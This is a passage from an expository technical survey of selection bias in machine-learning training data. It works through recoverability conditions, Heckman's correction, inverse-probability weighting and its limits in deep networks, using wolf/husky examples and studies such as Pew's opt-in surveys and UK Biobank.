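*SPAGBias* (Su, Lou et al., 2026) asked six models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, such as a kitchen or a garage. GPT-4 significantly favoured one gender for 55 of them. Men and women spend different amounts of time in some of these places, so a preference alone is not evidence of selection. The paper reports that the models' associations were much stronger than the real differences, but selection, reporting bias and exaggeration by the model could each have caused that. Dates are a cleaner test because the balance of men and women has changed little over time.

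Comparing sources that select people differently could separate these explanations. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* recommends a similar approach in medicine, where researchers can compare several control groups with known figures for the population. For pronouns, researchers could train one model on biographies and another on birth registers, which include nearly everyone. If selection explains the trend, only the model trained on biographies should learn it.

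### Can balancing the data remove the link?

McMilin claims that balancing the training data cannot remove this kind of association. Her argument relies on a theorem by Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, which states that P(label | input) can be recovered from selected data alone only if S gives no further information about the label once the input is known. In the five-equation model with γ at 0, S gives a lot of information about the label, because selected cases tend to have high G. McMilin concluded in the earlier paper that the only remedy was to give the learned prediction zero weight whenever the text is gender-neutral, so she turned to detecting such sentences instead of correcting the predictions.

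She did not test balancing in an experiment, and the theorem does not rule it out when outside information is available. In the invented Wikipedia data, counting each woman born in 1801 ten times and each woman born in 1951 twice would make half the biographies female in both years, so birth year would no longer predict gender. These weights come from knowing that half the people born in each year were girls, which cannot be learned from the biographies.

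The claim is therefore correct for balancing that uses only the selected data, but too strong as a general rule. Balancing a real web crawl would be much harder than balancing this example, because someone would have to identify the gender and date of birth of everyone the text mentions. It would also remove only the link between gender and date of birth. The five women from 1801 might all be queens and novelists, and counting each of them ten times would still leave out women with other occupations, such as farmers.

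## When the intended concept can be recovered in principle

A probability is recoverable if the selected data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) define this to mean that any two populations that fit the assumptions and would produce the same selected data must also agree on the probability. If even one such pair disagrees, no statistical method can recover the probability from the selected data.

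The target population has 250 distant photographs of each combination of animal (wolf or husky) and ground (snow or no snow), so the correct probability of a wolf is 0.5 with or without snow. Suppose half of these photographs have an inclusion probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. What a model learns depends on which photographs are in each half.

### Selection on the ground, the animal or both

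| Expected photos in the training data | Ground only: 0.8 with snow, 0.2 without | Animal only: 0.8 for wolves, 0.2 for huskies | Both: 0.8 for wolves in snow and huskies without it, 0.2 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wolf without snow | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Husky in snow | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Husky without snow | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| P(wolf \| snow) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
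| P(wolf \| no snow) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Selecting photographs by the ground they show raises the share of snowy photographs from 50% to 80%. But it removes wolves and huskies from the snowy photographs at the same rate, so the model still learns the correct probability of 0.5 that a snowy photograph shows a wolf. The model would also learn the correct probability if animal and ground were related in the population. If 80% of all snowy photographs showed wolves, 80% of the snowy photographs in the training data would too.

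Selection on the animal multiplies the odds of a wolf by 4 for every input. This factor cancels when we divide the odds with snow by the odds without it, so the odds ratio is the same in the data as in the population. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease separately from people without it. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the general condition under which selected data yield the correct odds ratio. A model trained on data selected this way can rank photographs correctly from least to most likely to show a wolf, even though all its probabilities are too high.

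Knowing the share of wolves in the population is enough to correct those probabilities. The odds of a wolf are 400 to 100 in the training data and 1 to 1 in the population, so the model's odds are four times too high. Dividing them by 4 brings the probability back to 0.5. Likewise, dividing the odds by 50 corrects the model's estimate for the blurred photograph of a street, because flooded streets were 50 times as likely as wet ones to be included.

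When selection depends on both, knowing the share of wolves in the population doesn't help, because it is one half, the same as in the training data.

### Two populations that produce the same data

The third case is not recoverable because a second population with a different P(wolf | snow) would produce the same data. One such population has 400 wolves in snow, 100 wolves without snow, 100 huskies in snow and 400 huskies without snow, with every photograph having an inclusion probability of 0.5.

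| | First population | Included | Second population | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 250 | 250 × 0.8 = 200 | 400 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Wolf without snow | 250 | 250 × 0.2 = 50 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Husky in snow | 250 | 250 × 0.2 = 50 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Husky without snow | 250 | 250 × 0.8 = 200 | 400 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |

P(wolf | snow) is 0.5 in the first population and 0.8 in the second. A model trained on these data learns 0.8, which is correct only for the second, and nothing in the data indicates which population they came from.

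Both populations also have 1,000 photographs, of which 500 show wolves and 500 show snow, and half of each population ends up in the data. Even if a designer could look up all of these facts, the population could contain any number of photographs of wolves in snow from 200 to 450, so P(wolf | snow) could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

The second population has no selection bias. This is consistent with our assumption that selection depends on both animal and ground, because an arrow in a causal graph allows an effect but doesn't require one. The argument would also hold if we required a nonzero effect. Moving a few photographs between the cells of the second population, and adjusting the inclusion probabilities slightly to compensate, would make selection depend on both variables and still leave P(wolf | snow) near 0.8.

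Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of this kind for selection on the label alone. In the wolf example, selection on the animal would produce the same counts as a population with 400 wolves and 100 huskies on each kind of ground, where each animal is sampled with probability 0.5. That population has 800 wolves instead of 500, so knowing the share of wolves in the population rules it out.

An extra assumption can also rule out one of the populations. Suppose the designer assumes that the effects of animal and ground on inclusion multiply, so selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged. The odds ratio together with the shares of wolves and snow then determines all four counts. Under this assumption, the data above must have come from the second population. If the photographs really came from the first, the designer would wrongly conclude that the 0.8 was correct and could not detect the mistake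 from the selected data.

### Reading the answer from a causal graph

McMilin's argument about balancing rests on a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues. In full, it states that, without outside data, P(label | input) is recoverable exactly when S is independent of the label given the input in the causal graph. If it is independent, then

P(label | input) = P(label | input, S=1),

so the model needs no correction. The other direction is harder to prove, because it requires a pair of disagreeing populations for every graph that fails the condition.

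Checking the condition requires tracing every path between S and the label in the graph, regardless of which way the arrows point. Holding the input fixed blocks a path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path meet at the input. The input is then a collider, and holding it fixed opens the path. Any other collider blocks a path unless the collider or something it affects is part of the input.

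Selection can fail this test even if neither the input nor the label affects it. Suppose wolves live mostly in the mountains and huskies mostly in the valleys. In a mild country, where people write in English, snow lies only in the mountains. In a cold country, where people write in another language, it lies everywhere. A filter for English captions keeps 80% of the photographs from the mild country and 20% of those from the cold one, whatever they show. The path is

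S ← country → snow ← altitude → animal

Two arrows point to "snow". A snowy photograph from the mild country must come from the mountains, so it probably shows a wolf. Suppose the population has 100 snowy photographs from the mild country, 90 of them of wolves, and 400 from the cold country, 160 of them of wolves. P(wolf | snow) is then 250/500, or 0.5. The filter keeps 80 of these photographs from each country, including 72 of wolves from the mild country and 32 of wolves from the cold one, so P(wolf | snow) in the training data is 104/160, or 0.65.

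The filter is harmful only because altitude affects which animal lives where, and so links the filter to the label. A designer who checked only whether the filter used the picture would have missed this link.

The graph shows which variables may affect each other, but not how, so a probability can be recoverable for a reason the graph doesn't show. For the sharp photographs, for example, the probability is recoverable even when selection depends on the animal, but to show this a designer has to add the assumption that the picture determines the label. The theorem also applies only to inputs that occur in the selected data. If the filter removed every photograph without snow, nobody could estimate P(wolf | no snow) from what was left.

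### Adding a variable from outside the sample

In the example with two countries, the designer can recover P(wolf | snow) by taking the country into account. Within each country, the filter keeps wolves and huskies at the same rate, so the selected data give the right probability for each one. The only mistake is in how much each country counts. Bareinboim and colleagues give the general formula, in which c stands for the value of an additional variable, or set of variables:

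P(label | input) = Σ_c P(label | input, c, S=1) × P(c | input)

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from data on the whole target population. Of all snowy photographs, 20% come from the mild country and 80% from the cold one, so P(wolf | snow) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The formula works only if the training data record c alongside the input and the label. The designer must also know how c is distributed for each input in the target population. A reference sample of unlabeled photographs with their countries would provide this. The formula needs each country's share of the snowy photographs, so its share of all photographs would not be enough. The training data must also include snowy photographs from every country that has them in the target population.

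The most demanding condition is that S is independent of the label given the input and c. In the example, this condition would fail if English-speaking tourists visited the cold country to photograph wolves, while locals photographed their huskies and wrote about them in their own language. The filter would then favour wolves within the cold country too, and the first factor in the formula would be wrong.

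The additional variable doesn't have to be a cause of selection. Altitude would work as well as country here because it lies on the same path between S and the animal, even though the filter doesn't use altitude. A designer whose photographs have GPS coordinates could choose either. For repairing web crawls more generally, possible choices of c include the caption's language, the year and the type of website. These variables won't be enough if people also choose what to post for reasons that affect the label and that the variables don't capture.

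Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. They also considered the case where nobody has measured c in the population. One could then try to recover P(c | input) from the selected data using a further variable, recover that variable's distribution using another, and so on. They proved that when the population data include the input but not the label, such a chain never succeeds where using the formula directly would fail.

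### Recent extensions

The formula sums over separate categories, but many inputs and outcomes are continuous. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) replaces the sum with two regressions. In its example, a bank wants to know how income affects the risk of default, but sees defaults only among people it lent to. The first regression, fitted to borrowers, predicts default from income, spending and other variables. The second step averages those predictions over the values that the other variables take in an unselected group of people. The method can also adjust for common causes of income and default if suitable variables are available.

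In Hafer and Marx's simulations, the method recovered the true relationship, while an ordinary regression on the selected data was systematically wrong. The simulations favoured the method because the regressions included the same kinds of terms, such as squares, that had generated the data. In one simulation, the selected data included only cases where the sum of two variables was below a threshold. For any value of the first variable, high values of the second were therefore missing, and the regression had to extrapolate to them. Hafer and Marx warn that regions with little selected data are hard to estimate and that the method needs the right terms.

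*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) applies a similar formula to experiments with unrepresentative participants. In its invented drug trial, half of all patients were severely ill and half mildly ill, but the severely ill had a 70% chance of taking part and the mildly ill 30%. The true recovery rates were 81% with the new drug and 60% with the standard one, while the trial gave 77% and 53%. Giving severe and mild cases equal weight changed these estimates to 82% and 61%. Because the trial assigned drugs at random, the only outside information needed was the share of severe cases among all patients.

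He and colleagues also simulated a trial with a continuous outcome and between 100 and 4,000 participants. They measured error as distance from the true distribution of outcomes, using one of several possible measures. As the trial grew, the error stayed at about 0.33 to 0.34 without the correction and fell from 0.13 to 0.04 with it. They acknowledge that the method depends on precise outside information. It could be useful for datasets like ObjectNet, in which object placement was randomized but the workers had chosen to take part. ObjectNet gives a fair estimate of how rotation affects a model's accuracy in those workers' homes, but extending the estimate to all homes would require knowing how the homes differ.

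### Heckman's correction

Sometimes no recorded variable separates selection from the label. Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) proposed a correction for such cases that relies on assumptions about the form of the missing information. He applied it to women's work and pay. As Hünermund and Bareinboim explain in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), he had wages for 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967, but a woman's market wage is visible only if she has a job. She takes a job if it pays more than the lowest wage she would accept. Unrecorded traits may affect both this decision and her pay, so the causal graph has a hidden common cause of S and the wage. The relationship therefore cannot be recovered from the graph alone.

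Heckman's model has one equation for selection and one for the outcome. In the notation of Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, they are

S = 1 if w·γ + u > 0, otherwise 0

y = f(x) + ε, observed only if S = 1

Here w contains the recorded influences on selection, γ their weights, and x the recorded influences on the outcome y. The unrecorded influences are u and ε. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, in which u has standard deviation 1 and ε has standard deviation σ. The average outcome among selected cases is then

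f(x) + ρσ × λ(w·γ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

A case with score t is selected with probability Φ(t), the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. The height of the normal curve at t is φ(t). The ratio λ = φ(t)/Φ(t), called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of u among selected cases with that score. A woman with a score of 1 has an 84% chance of working, and λ is 0.29. With a score of -1, her chance is 16% and λ is 1.53. Most women with the lower score don't work, so one who does probably has a strong unrecorded reason. If such reasons are associated with higher pay, her wage overstates what similar women without jobs could earn.

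An ordinary regression on the selected cases leaves out the λ term, which is the "specification error" in Heckman's title. His correction first estimates each woman's score from data on women with and without jobs. It then adds λ as a variable to the wage regression and uses only f(x) to predict wages for the whole population.

This works best with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. The lecture notes *Econometrics I 19* list children as an influence on the lowest wage a woman would accept, but not on the wage she is offered. Suppose two groups of women have the same education and experience, but only one group has small children. Among the women without small children, 84% work, earning an average of $10.58 an hour. Among those with small children, 16% work, earning an average of $13.05. If children don't affect wage offers, the $2.47 difference must come from selection.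 The two values of λ differ by 1.24, so ρσ is about 2, and the average wage offered to all these women is 10.58 - 2 × 0.29, or about $10. But if employers offer mothers lower wages, the $2.47 difference understates the effect of selection and the estimate is wrong.

Without such a variable, λ depends only on things that may also affect the outcome. The correction must then rely on the assumed normal curve to separate the effect of selection from f(x). This is especially risky with a neural network, which can fit almost any curve and may learn the effect of λ as part of f(x).

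In Howe's experiments, Heckman's two-step correction worked much better when the extra variable affected selection. The data came from a known curve plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between u and ε was 0.9. In the region where selection was least likely, an ordinary group of neural networks was off by 0.441 on average. Weighting the examples by their exact inclusion probabilities given the recorded variables raised the error to 0.678, because those probabilities did not reflect the noise. Heckman's correction reduced the error to 0.002, but the corrected networks had an error of 0.778 when the extra variable had no effect on selection.

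The correction's stated uncertainty did not reliably indicate how wrong its predictions could be. In the same region, its 90% intervals contained the outcome 88.9% of the time with the extra variable and 40.3% of the time without it. A version of the correction that estimates both equations together reached 84.7% without the variable, but only because its intervals were very wide. Its predictions were off by 0.582. Howe generated the noise from the normal distribution that the correction assumes, so real data could give worse results even with a good extra variable.

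Howe also tried the correction on published benchmark results, where researchers choose which data sets to report. Howe had no variable that affected this choice but not the scores. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation was at its limit of 1 or -1, a typical sign that the data cannot determine it.

Web data has the same problem. Howe suggests using the sensor, site or annotator that collected each example, but on the web the site usually affects what the example shows. A page's place in the network of links affects whether Common Crawl fetches it, but well-linked sites also publish different pictures from poorly linked ones, such as parish websites. Random crawler failures would be a better candidate because they don't depend on a page's content. But they could help only with selection by the crawler, not with the absence of floods that nobody photographed.

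For those floods, the day of the week might work, because more people are at home to take photographs on a Saturday but the day doesn't affect how high the river rises. However, Heckman's first step also needs data on the cases that selection left out. He knew the education and number of children of women without jobs, but a web crawl has no entry for a flood that nobody photographed. Someone would have to find the missing floods in another source, such as river gauge records.

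## Inverse-probability weighting and what it requires

Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) weights each included case by one over its inclusion probability. Suppose a designer knows that distant photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow each had a 0.8 chance of entering the training data, and that all other photographs had a 0.2 chance. Each included photograph in the first group then gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the others gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5.

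| | Included | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Wolf without snow | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Husky in snow | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Husky without snow | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

The weighted counts equal the population counts, so a model that fits them will learn that half of all snowy photographs show wolves. Working out this proportion requires the inclusion probabilities as well as the 500 photographs, because a quite different population could have produced the same photographs.

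### Why the weights work

Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, which is the penalty for its predictions. Let z stand for a case (an input with its label) and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it. The designer wants a low average over the target population, Σ P(z) × ℓ(z), but ordinary training minimises the average over included cases, Σ P(z | S=1) × ℓ(z). By Bayes' rule,

P(z | S=1) = P(z) × P(S=1 | z) / P(S=1)

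If each case gets the weight w(z) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | z), the selection terms cancel:

Σ P(z | S=1) × w(z) × ℓ(z) = Σ P(z) × ℓ(z)

P(S=1) is the same for every case, so leaving it out, as in the table, doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

Without weights, training favoured the model that outputs 0.8 when there is snow and 0.2 when there is none. Weighting raises that model's average loss from 0.50 to 0.92, so training now favours the model that always outputs 0.5, whose loss stays at 0.69.

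Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, proved this result for selection that depends only on the input. She illustrated it with charity donation records, keeping donors from the lower four of eight income levels with probability 0.3 and donors from the upper four with probability 0.9. Richer donors gave more, so the average donation in the selected records was consistently too high. With weights, the estimates averaged 15.62 over 1,000 repetitions, the same as the average for all donors, but they varied slightly more than the unweighted estimates. She knew the right weights because she had set the selection probabilities herself. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give a version in which inclusion may also depend on the label.

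When selection depends only on the input, a flexible enough model learns the right probabilities without weights, given enough data. A simpler model can't fit every input well, and selection affects which inputs it fits best. In one of Zadrozny's experiments, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to be included in the training data. Selection bias harmed logistic regression less as the training set grew. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes and tolerates some errors, continued to perform worse than one trained on unbiased data.

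Zadrozny considers weights more important for testing a model than for training it, because a test score is always an average over inputs. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of snowy photographs and 60% of the others, and snowy photographs are four times as likely to be on the web. In a population where half the photographs show snow, the classifier is right 75% of the time, but it will score 84% on held-out web photographs. Weighting the test photographs brings the score back to 75%.

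### Accounting for everything that drives selection

Weights that leave out a cause of selection may correct nothing. Of the 500 snowy photographs in the wolf and husky population, 250 entered the training data, and so did 250 of the 500 without snow. A designer who based the weights on snow alone would give every photograph a 0.5 chance of inclusion. Every weight would then be 2, and P(wolf | snow) would stay at 0.8. Basing the weights on the animal alone would have the same result.

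Zadrozny recommends including every variable that affects selection in the model's input. A model that predicts a treatment's side effects should use whatever doctors considered when deciding whom to treat, even if it has no direct effect on the side effects. If selection also depends on something outside the input, she sees no hope of learning the right rule unless the variables that control selection are recorded for every case, including the excluded ones. This is a problem for a flood detector, because the flood it has to detect is itself a reason to take the photograph. Correct weights would have to reflect how often people photograph flooded streets and how often they photograph streets that are only wet.

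Liu lists another assumption, that every case in the sample belongs to the target population. Social media data can violate it if people say they live in the Netherlands but don't. Similarly, if the target population is real streets, an AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened doesn't belong to it, so the picture's correct weight is zero, however likely a crawler is to fetch it.

### Cases with no chance of inclusion

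Positivity requires every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of being included. Suppose nobody ever posts a picture of a husky in snow. The training data then contain 200 wolves in snow, 50 wolves without snow and 200 huskies without snow, and weighting turns each count into 250. P(wolf | no snow) is now correct, but P(wolf | snow) is 1 with or without weights, because there are no photographs of huskies in snow to weight more heavily.

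Bernstein, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights*, studied a registry of potential volunteers for medical research. Any adult could join, but most members came from Southern California, and people elsewhere had almost no chance of being in it. To draw conclusions about the whole United States, the researchers had to assume that the relationship between ethnicity and willingness to take part in research was the same in every state.

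A lack of positivity is easy to confuse with not knowing the weights. In the original wolf sample, the designer can't calculate the correct weights from the photographs alone, but could do so if the inclusion probabilities were known. If nobody posts huskies in snow, no correct weights exist, even if the designer knows every inclusion probability. The designer would need new photographs or an extra assumption, for example that huskies are as common in snow as out of it.

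Weighting software may not reveal that a group is missing, because it computes weights only for cases in the sample, and those weights look normal. One check is to divide each kind of case's share of the population by its share of the sample, then average these ratios over the sample. The average should be 1. Without huskies in snow it is 0.75, because the sample covers only three quarters of the population. The check doesn't work on weights that the software has already rescaled to average 1.

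A tiny inclusion probability satisfies positivity but may not help much. If each of the 250 photographs of huskies in snow has a 0.001 chance of inclusion, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains none of them. Weighting is still right on average, but only because an occasional sample includes one such photograph with a weight of 1,000.

Several biased sources can sometimes satisfy positivity together. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) shows how to combine sources that jointly cover the population and overlap sufficiently, if we know how each one selects its examples. Suppose a dog club posts only huskies, but is equally likely to post them with and without snow. The web sample implies 250 huskies without snow, and the club's pictures show that there are as many in snow. If the club posted huskies only in snow, the two sources would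 not overlap, and nobody could tell whether the club's pictures represented 25 huskies or 2,500.

### The cost of uneven weights

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few cases can dominate the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. In the wolf sample, 400 photographs each have a weight of 1.25 and 100 each have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,125, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,125 = 320, compared with 500 actual photographs.

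If the inclusion probabilities were 0.98 and 0.02, the effective sample size would be about 39. The expected sample would still have 500 photographs, but ten of them would each have a weight of 50 and together make up half the total weight. Five of those ten would be huskies in snow. By chance, a sample could easily have three or seven instead, which would change the estimate of P(wolf | snow) to about 0.63 or 0.42.

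Less extreme weights give steadier estimates but leave some of the bias. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a method that raises each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Taking the square root of the weights in the original wolf sample would raise the effective sample size from 320 to 450, but P(wolf | snow) would be 0.67 instead of 0.5. This compromise makes more sense for small samples, because random error shrinks as a sample grows and the remaining bias does not.

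In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) propose making predictions only for patients whom the sample represents. One neural network identifies whether a patient resembles those in the study, and another predicts the outcome for patients who do. They report better results than existing corrections on synthetic and partly synthetic data, but the remaining patients get no prediction.

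### Estimating weights from a reference sample

Nobody sets the inclusion probabilities for web data, so designers have to estimate them. This is easiest when there are records of the excluded cases. For example, a hospital records the ages and symptoms of untreated patients, so a classifier can learn to predict who was treated. Web data has no such records, but designers can use a reference sample, which is a smaller data set drawn from the target population by a known sampling design.

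The designer combines the two data sets and trains a classifier to predict which one each case came from. For cases with given properties, the odds that a case came from the web sample are proportional to

P(properties | S=1) / P(properties)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the inclusion probability, so the weight is proportional to one over the odds.

Suppose the reference sample is 100 random photographs from the wolf and husky population, 25 for each combination of animal and ground. The web sample has 200 wolves in snow, so the odds that such a photograph comes from the web sample rather than the reference sample are 200 to 25, or 8. For wolves without snow, the odds are 50 to 25, or 2. The weights are the inverses of these odds, 0.125 and 0.5. The second weight is four times the first, the same ratio as 5 to 1.25.

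Now suppose the reference sample records only whether there is snow on the ground. It has 50 photographs with snow and 50 without, while the web sample has 250 of each. The odds are 5 for both, so all the weights are equal and P(wolf | snow) stays at 0.8. The classifier can't separate the two data sets, which a designer might wrongly take as a sign that the web sample is representative. The method can correct for variables that both data sets record, and for others only to the extent that they are related to the recorded ones.

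A reference sample that records both the animal and the ground in each photograph would also give P(wolf | snow) directly. Weighting is useful when the designer needs something the sample lacks, such as the images for training a model.

The estimated weights need adjusting if the reference sample favours some groups. The national health survey that Bernstein and colleagues used as a reference deliberately includes extra people who are over 65 or from minority groups. Without an adjustment, weighting would make the registry resemble the survey's participants instead of the American population. The method that Liu describes multiplies each estimated weight by a design weight, which is one divided by the known chance of being in the reference sample. Bernstein and colleagues did much the same by copying each survey participant in proportion to the design weight before training the classifier.

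### When the estimated weights are wrong

Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter most for cases that are rarely included. If the designer estimates an inclusion probability of 0.21 instead of 0.20, the weight is 4.76 instead of 5. If the error affects only huskies in snow, the estimate of P(wolf | snow) is 0.51 instead of 0.50. An estimate of 0.03 instead of 0.02 is off by the same amount, but the weight is 33 instead of 50, and the estimate of P(wolf | snow) is 0.60.

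Cortes and colleagues prove that, for certain learning methods, using wrong weights changes the error on the target population by at most a constant times the distance between the wrong weights and the right ones. These methods include kernel ridge regression, which fits flexible curves with a penalty for complexity. A stronger penalty makes the constant smaller. The same limit applies to the benefit of correct weights over no weights, so methods that are insensitive to errors in the weights also gain little from correct weighting.

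Doubly robust estimators add a second safeguard in the form of an outcome model, which predicts the label from the recorded variables. Liu credits Chen, Li and Wu (2020) with combining the two approaches for nonprobability samples. For an average, the estimate is

average prediction over the reference sample + weighted average of (label − prediction) over the web sample

In the earlier example of a filter for English captions, wolves made up 90% of the 100 snowy photographs from the mild country and 40% of the 400 from the cold one, or half of the total. The filter kept 80 from each country, so the correct weights are 1.25 and 5. If a wolf counts as 1 and a husky as 0, the estimates are:

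| Outcome model | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.9 for mild, 0.4 for cold | Wrong: all equal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong: 0.65 for both | Correct: 1.25 and 5 | 0.65 | -0.15 | 0.50 |
| Wrong: 0.65 for both | Wrong: all equal | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right, but both can fail for the same reason. If tourists' photographs make the filter favour wolves within the cold country too, an outcome model based on country will predict too many wolves, and weights based on country will not correct the excess.

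### How much bias weighting has removed

Online opt-in surveys, whose participants choose to join, are a good test of weighting because official statistics can show how wrong the results are. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, analysed over 30,000 interviews that three companies conducted for the Pew Research Center in 2016. They compared the answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality government surveys. Without weights, the average error was 8.4 percentage points.

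They tried weighting by demographic variables such as age and education, then added political ones such as party and voter registration. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample's totals for each variable match the population's. Matching finds the most similar respondent for each person in a reference sample and discards the unmatched respondents. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the survey from a model of the American population and calculated weights from its odds. The ranges below cover samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people.

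| Average error after weighting, in percentage points | Demographic variables | Demographic and political variables |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Matching | 7.5–7.9 | 6.0–7.3 |
| Classifier odds | 7.7 | 6.4–6.7 |

The best result removed only about 30% of the error. The choice of variables mattered more than the method, and the improvement was largest for questions related to the added variables. For political engagement, such as voting, the average error fell from 22.3 points without weights to 10.6 with both sets of variables. For questions about personal finances, the political variables made the results slightly worse. Larger samples hardly reduced the error. With raking on all the variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average reported margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3.

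Mercer and colleagues attribute the remaining error to differences between respondents and other adults that their variables did not capture. Some of it may instead come from false or careless answers, which weighting does not correct. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that weighting methods assume accurate answers, and cites evidence of substantial measurement error in opt-in surveys.

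Weighting did much better in UK Biobank, a health study that invited 9.2 million people and recruited 5.5% of them. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) estimated weights by comparing participants with census records of people who were eligible. The census had recorded poor health for 9.3% of eligible people, but only 4.4% of participants reported it. Weighting raised the participants' figure to 8.5%.

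The researchers also checked how pairs of variables were related. Among participants, older people were slightly less likely to report poor health than younger ones, while the census showed the opposite. For yes-or-no variables, the weights removed 87% of the bias in such relationships on average. This figure overstates how well the weights work, because they were based on the same variables. When the researchers re-estimated the weights without the two variables in each comparison, the weights still removed about 69% of the bias.

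This correction greatly reduced the study's precision. The distribution of the weights implied an effective sample size of 200,810 out of 491,268 participants, or 41%. A second calculation, based on the precision of particular regressions, put the effective sample size at 32% on average. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* reports a similar loss with different weights. Weighting mostly changed the size of genetic effects, not their direction, and the larger standard errors made new associations harder to find.

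The two studies probably reached different results largely because they tested different things. Even after van Alten and colleagues left out two variables, the weights still used closely related ones, such as home ownership when the comparison involved the number of cars. The Pew questions covered subjects such as volunteering and tablet ownership, which are harder to predict from age or party. The Pew results are probably the better guide for web data, since designers usually know little about how a photograph came to be posted. They may have only its caption, website and date, which don't show how many similar scenes nobody photographed.

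## Whether weights change what a large network learns

Even with the right weight for every photograph, a large neural network might learn much the same thing as it would without weights. Weights change how much each error counts toward the training loss, and a network that has fitted every training example has almost no errors left. If its loss on each photograph is close to zero, the weighted average is too, whether a husky in snow counts once or five times.

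The proof that the weighted training loss equals, on average, the loss on the target population still holds, but it applies to a model fixed in advance. Training picks a network because it fits the training photographs, so its loss on them, weighted or not, is weak evidence of its loss on others.

### Why the weights lose their effect

A model with one input shows how this happens. Suppose each photograph has a number for how wolf-like the animal looks. The least wolf-like wolf is at 1 and the most wolf-like husky is at -1. The model gives a photograph at x the score s(x − b) and answers "wolf" if the score is positive, so b is the boundary and s is how steeply the score rises. The loss is e^(−score) for a wolf and e^(score) for a husky, which for confident correct answers is nearly the same as the usual loss. If the wolf has four times the husky's weight, the total is

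4e^(−s(1−b)) + e^(−s(1+b))

For a given s, the loss is lowest at b = −ln 4/(2s), or about −0.69/s. The extra weight moves the boundary from 0 to −0.69 when s is 1, which is most of the way to the husky, but only to −0.07 when s is 10 and −0.007 when s is 100. Both animals are on the correct side of the boundary, so a larger s always lowers the loss. Training keeps raising s, and the boundary moves back toward the middle.

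Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear models. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, and the weights affect only how fast it does so. Convergence is slow because the bound on the remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound can mean going from a thousand steps to a million.

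A proof for neural networks shows that the margin ends up as wide as possible under any weights on the training examples, if the penalty on large parameters is weak enough. This is weaker than proving that the boundary stays the same, since two networks can have equally wide margins and different boundaries. The proof also doesn't cover networks that add constant terms at each layer, as many do.

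If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights do matter. A husky that looks more like a wolf than some wolves do gets a larger penalty as s rises, so s stops growing. Xu and colleagues showed that the weights then determine the solution on the part of the data that cannot be separated.

Weighting corrected the predictions for the distant photographs because the wolves and huskies in them seemed indistinguishable. But no two real photographs are identical, so a large network could memorise which grey dot was a wolf, and the weights could then lose their effect where they are needed.

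### Cats, dogs and extreme weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this effect in experiments before there was a theory for networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 small photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with 17 weightings ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated each weighting with nine random starting points.

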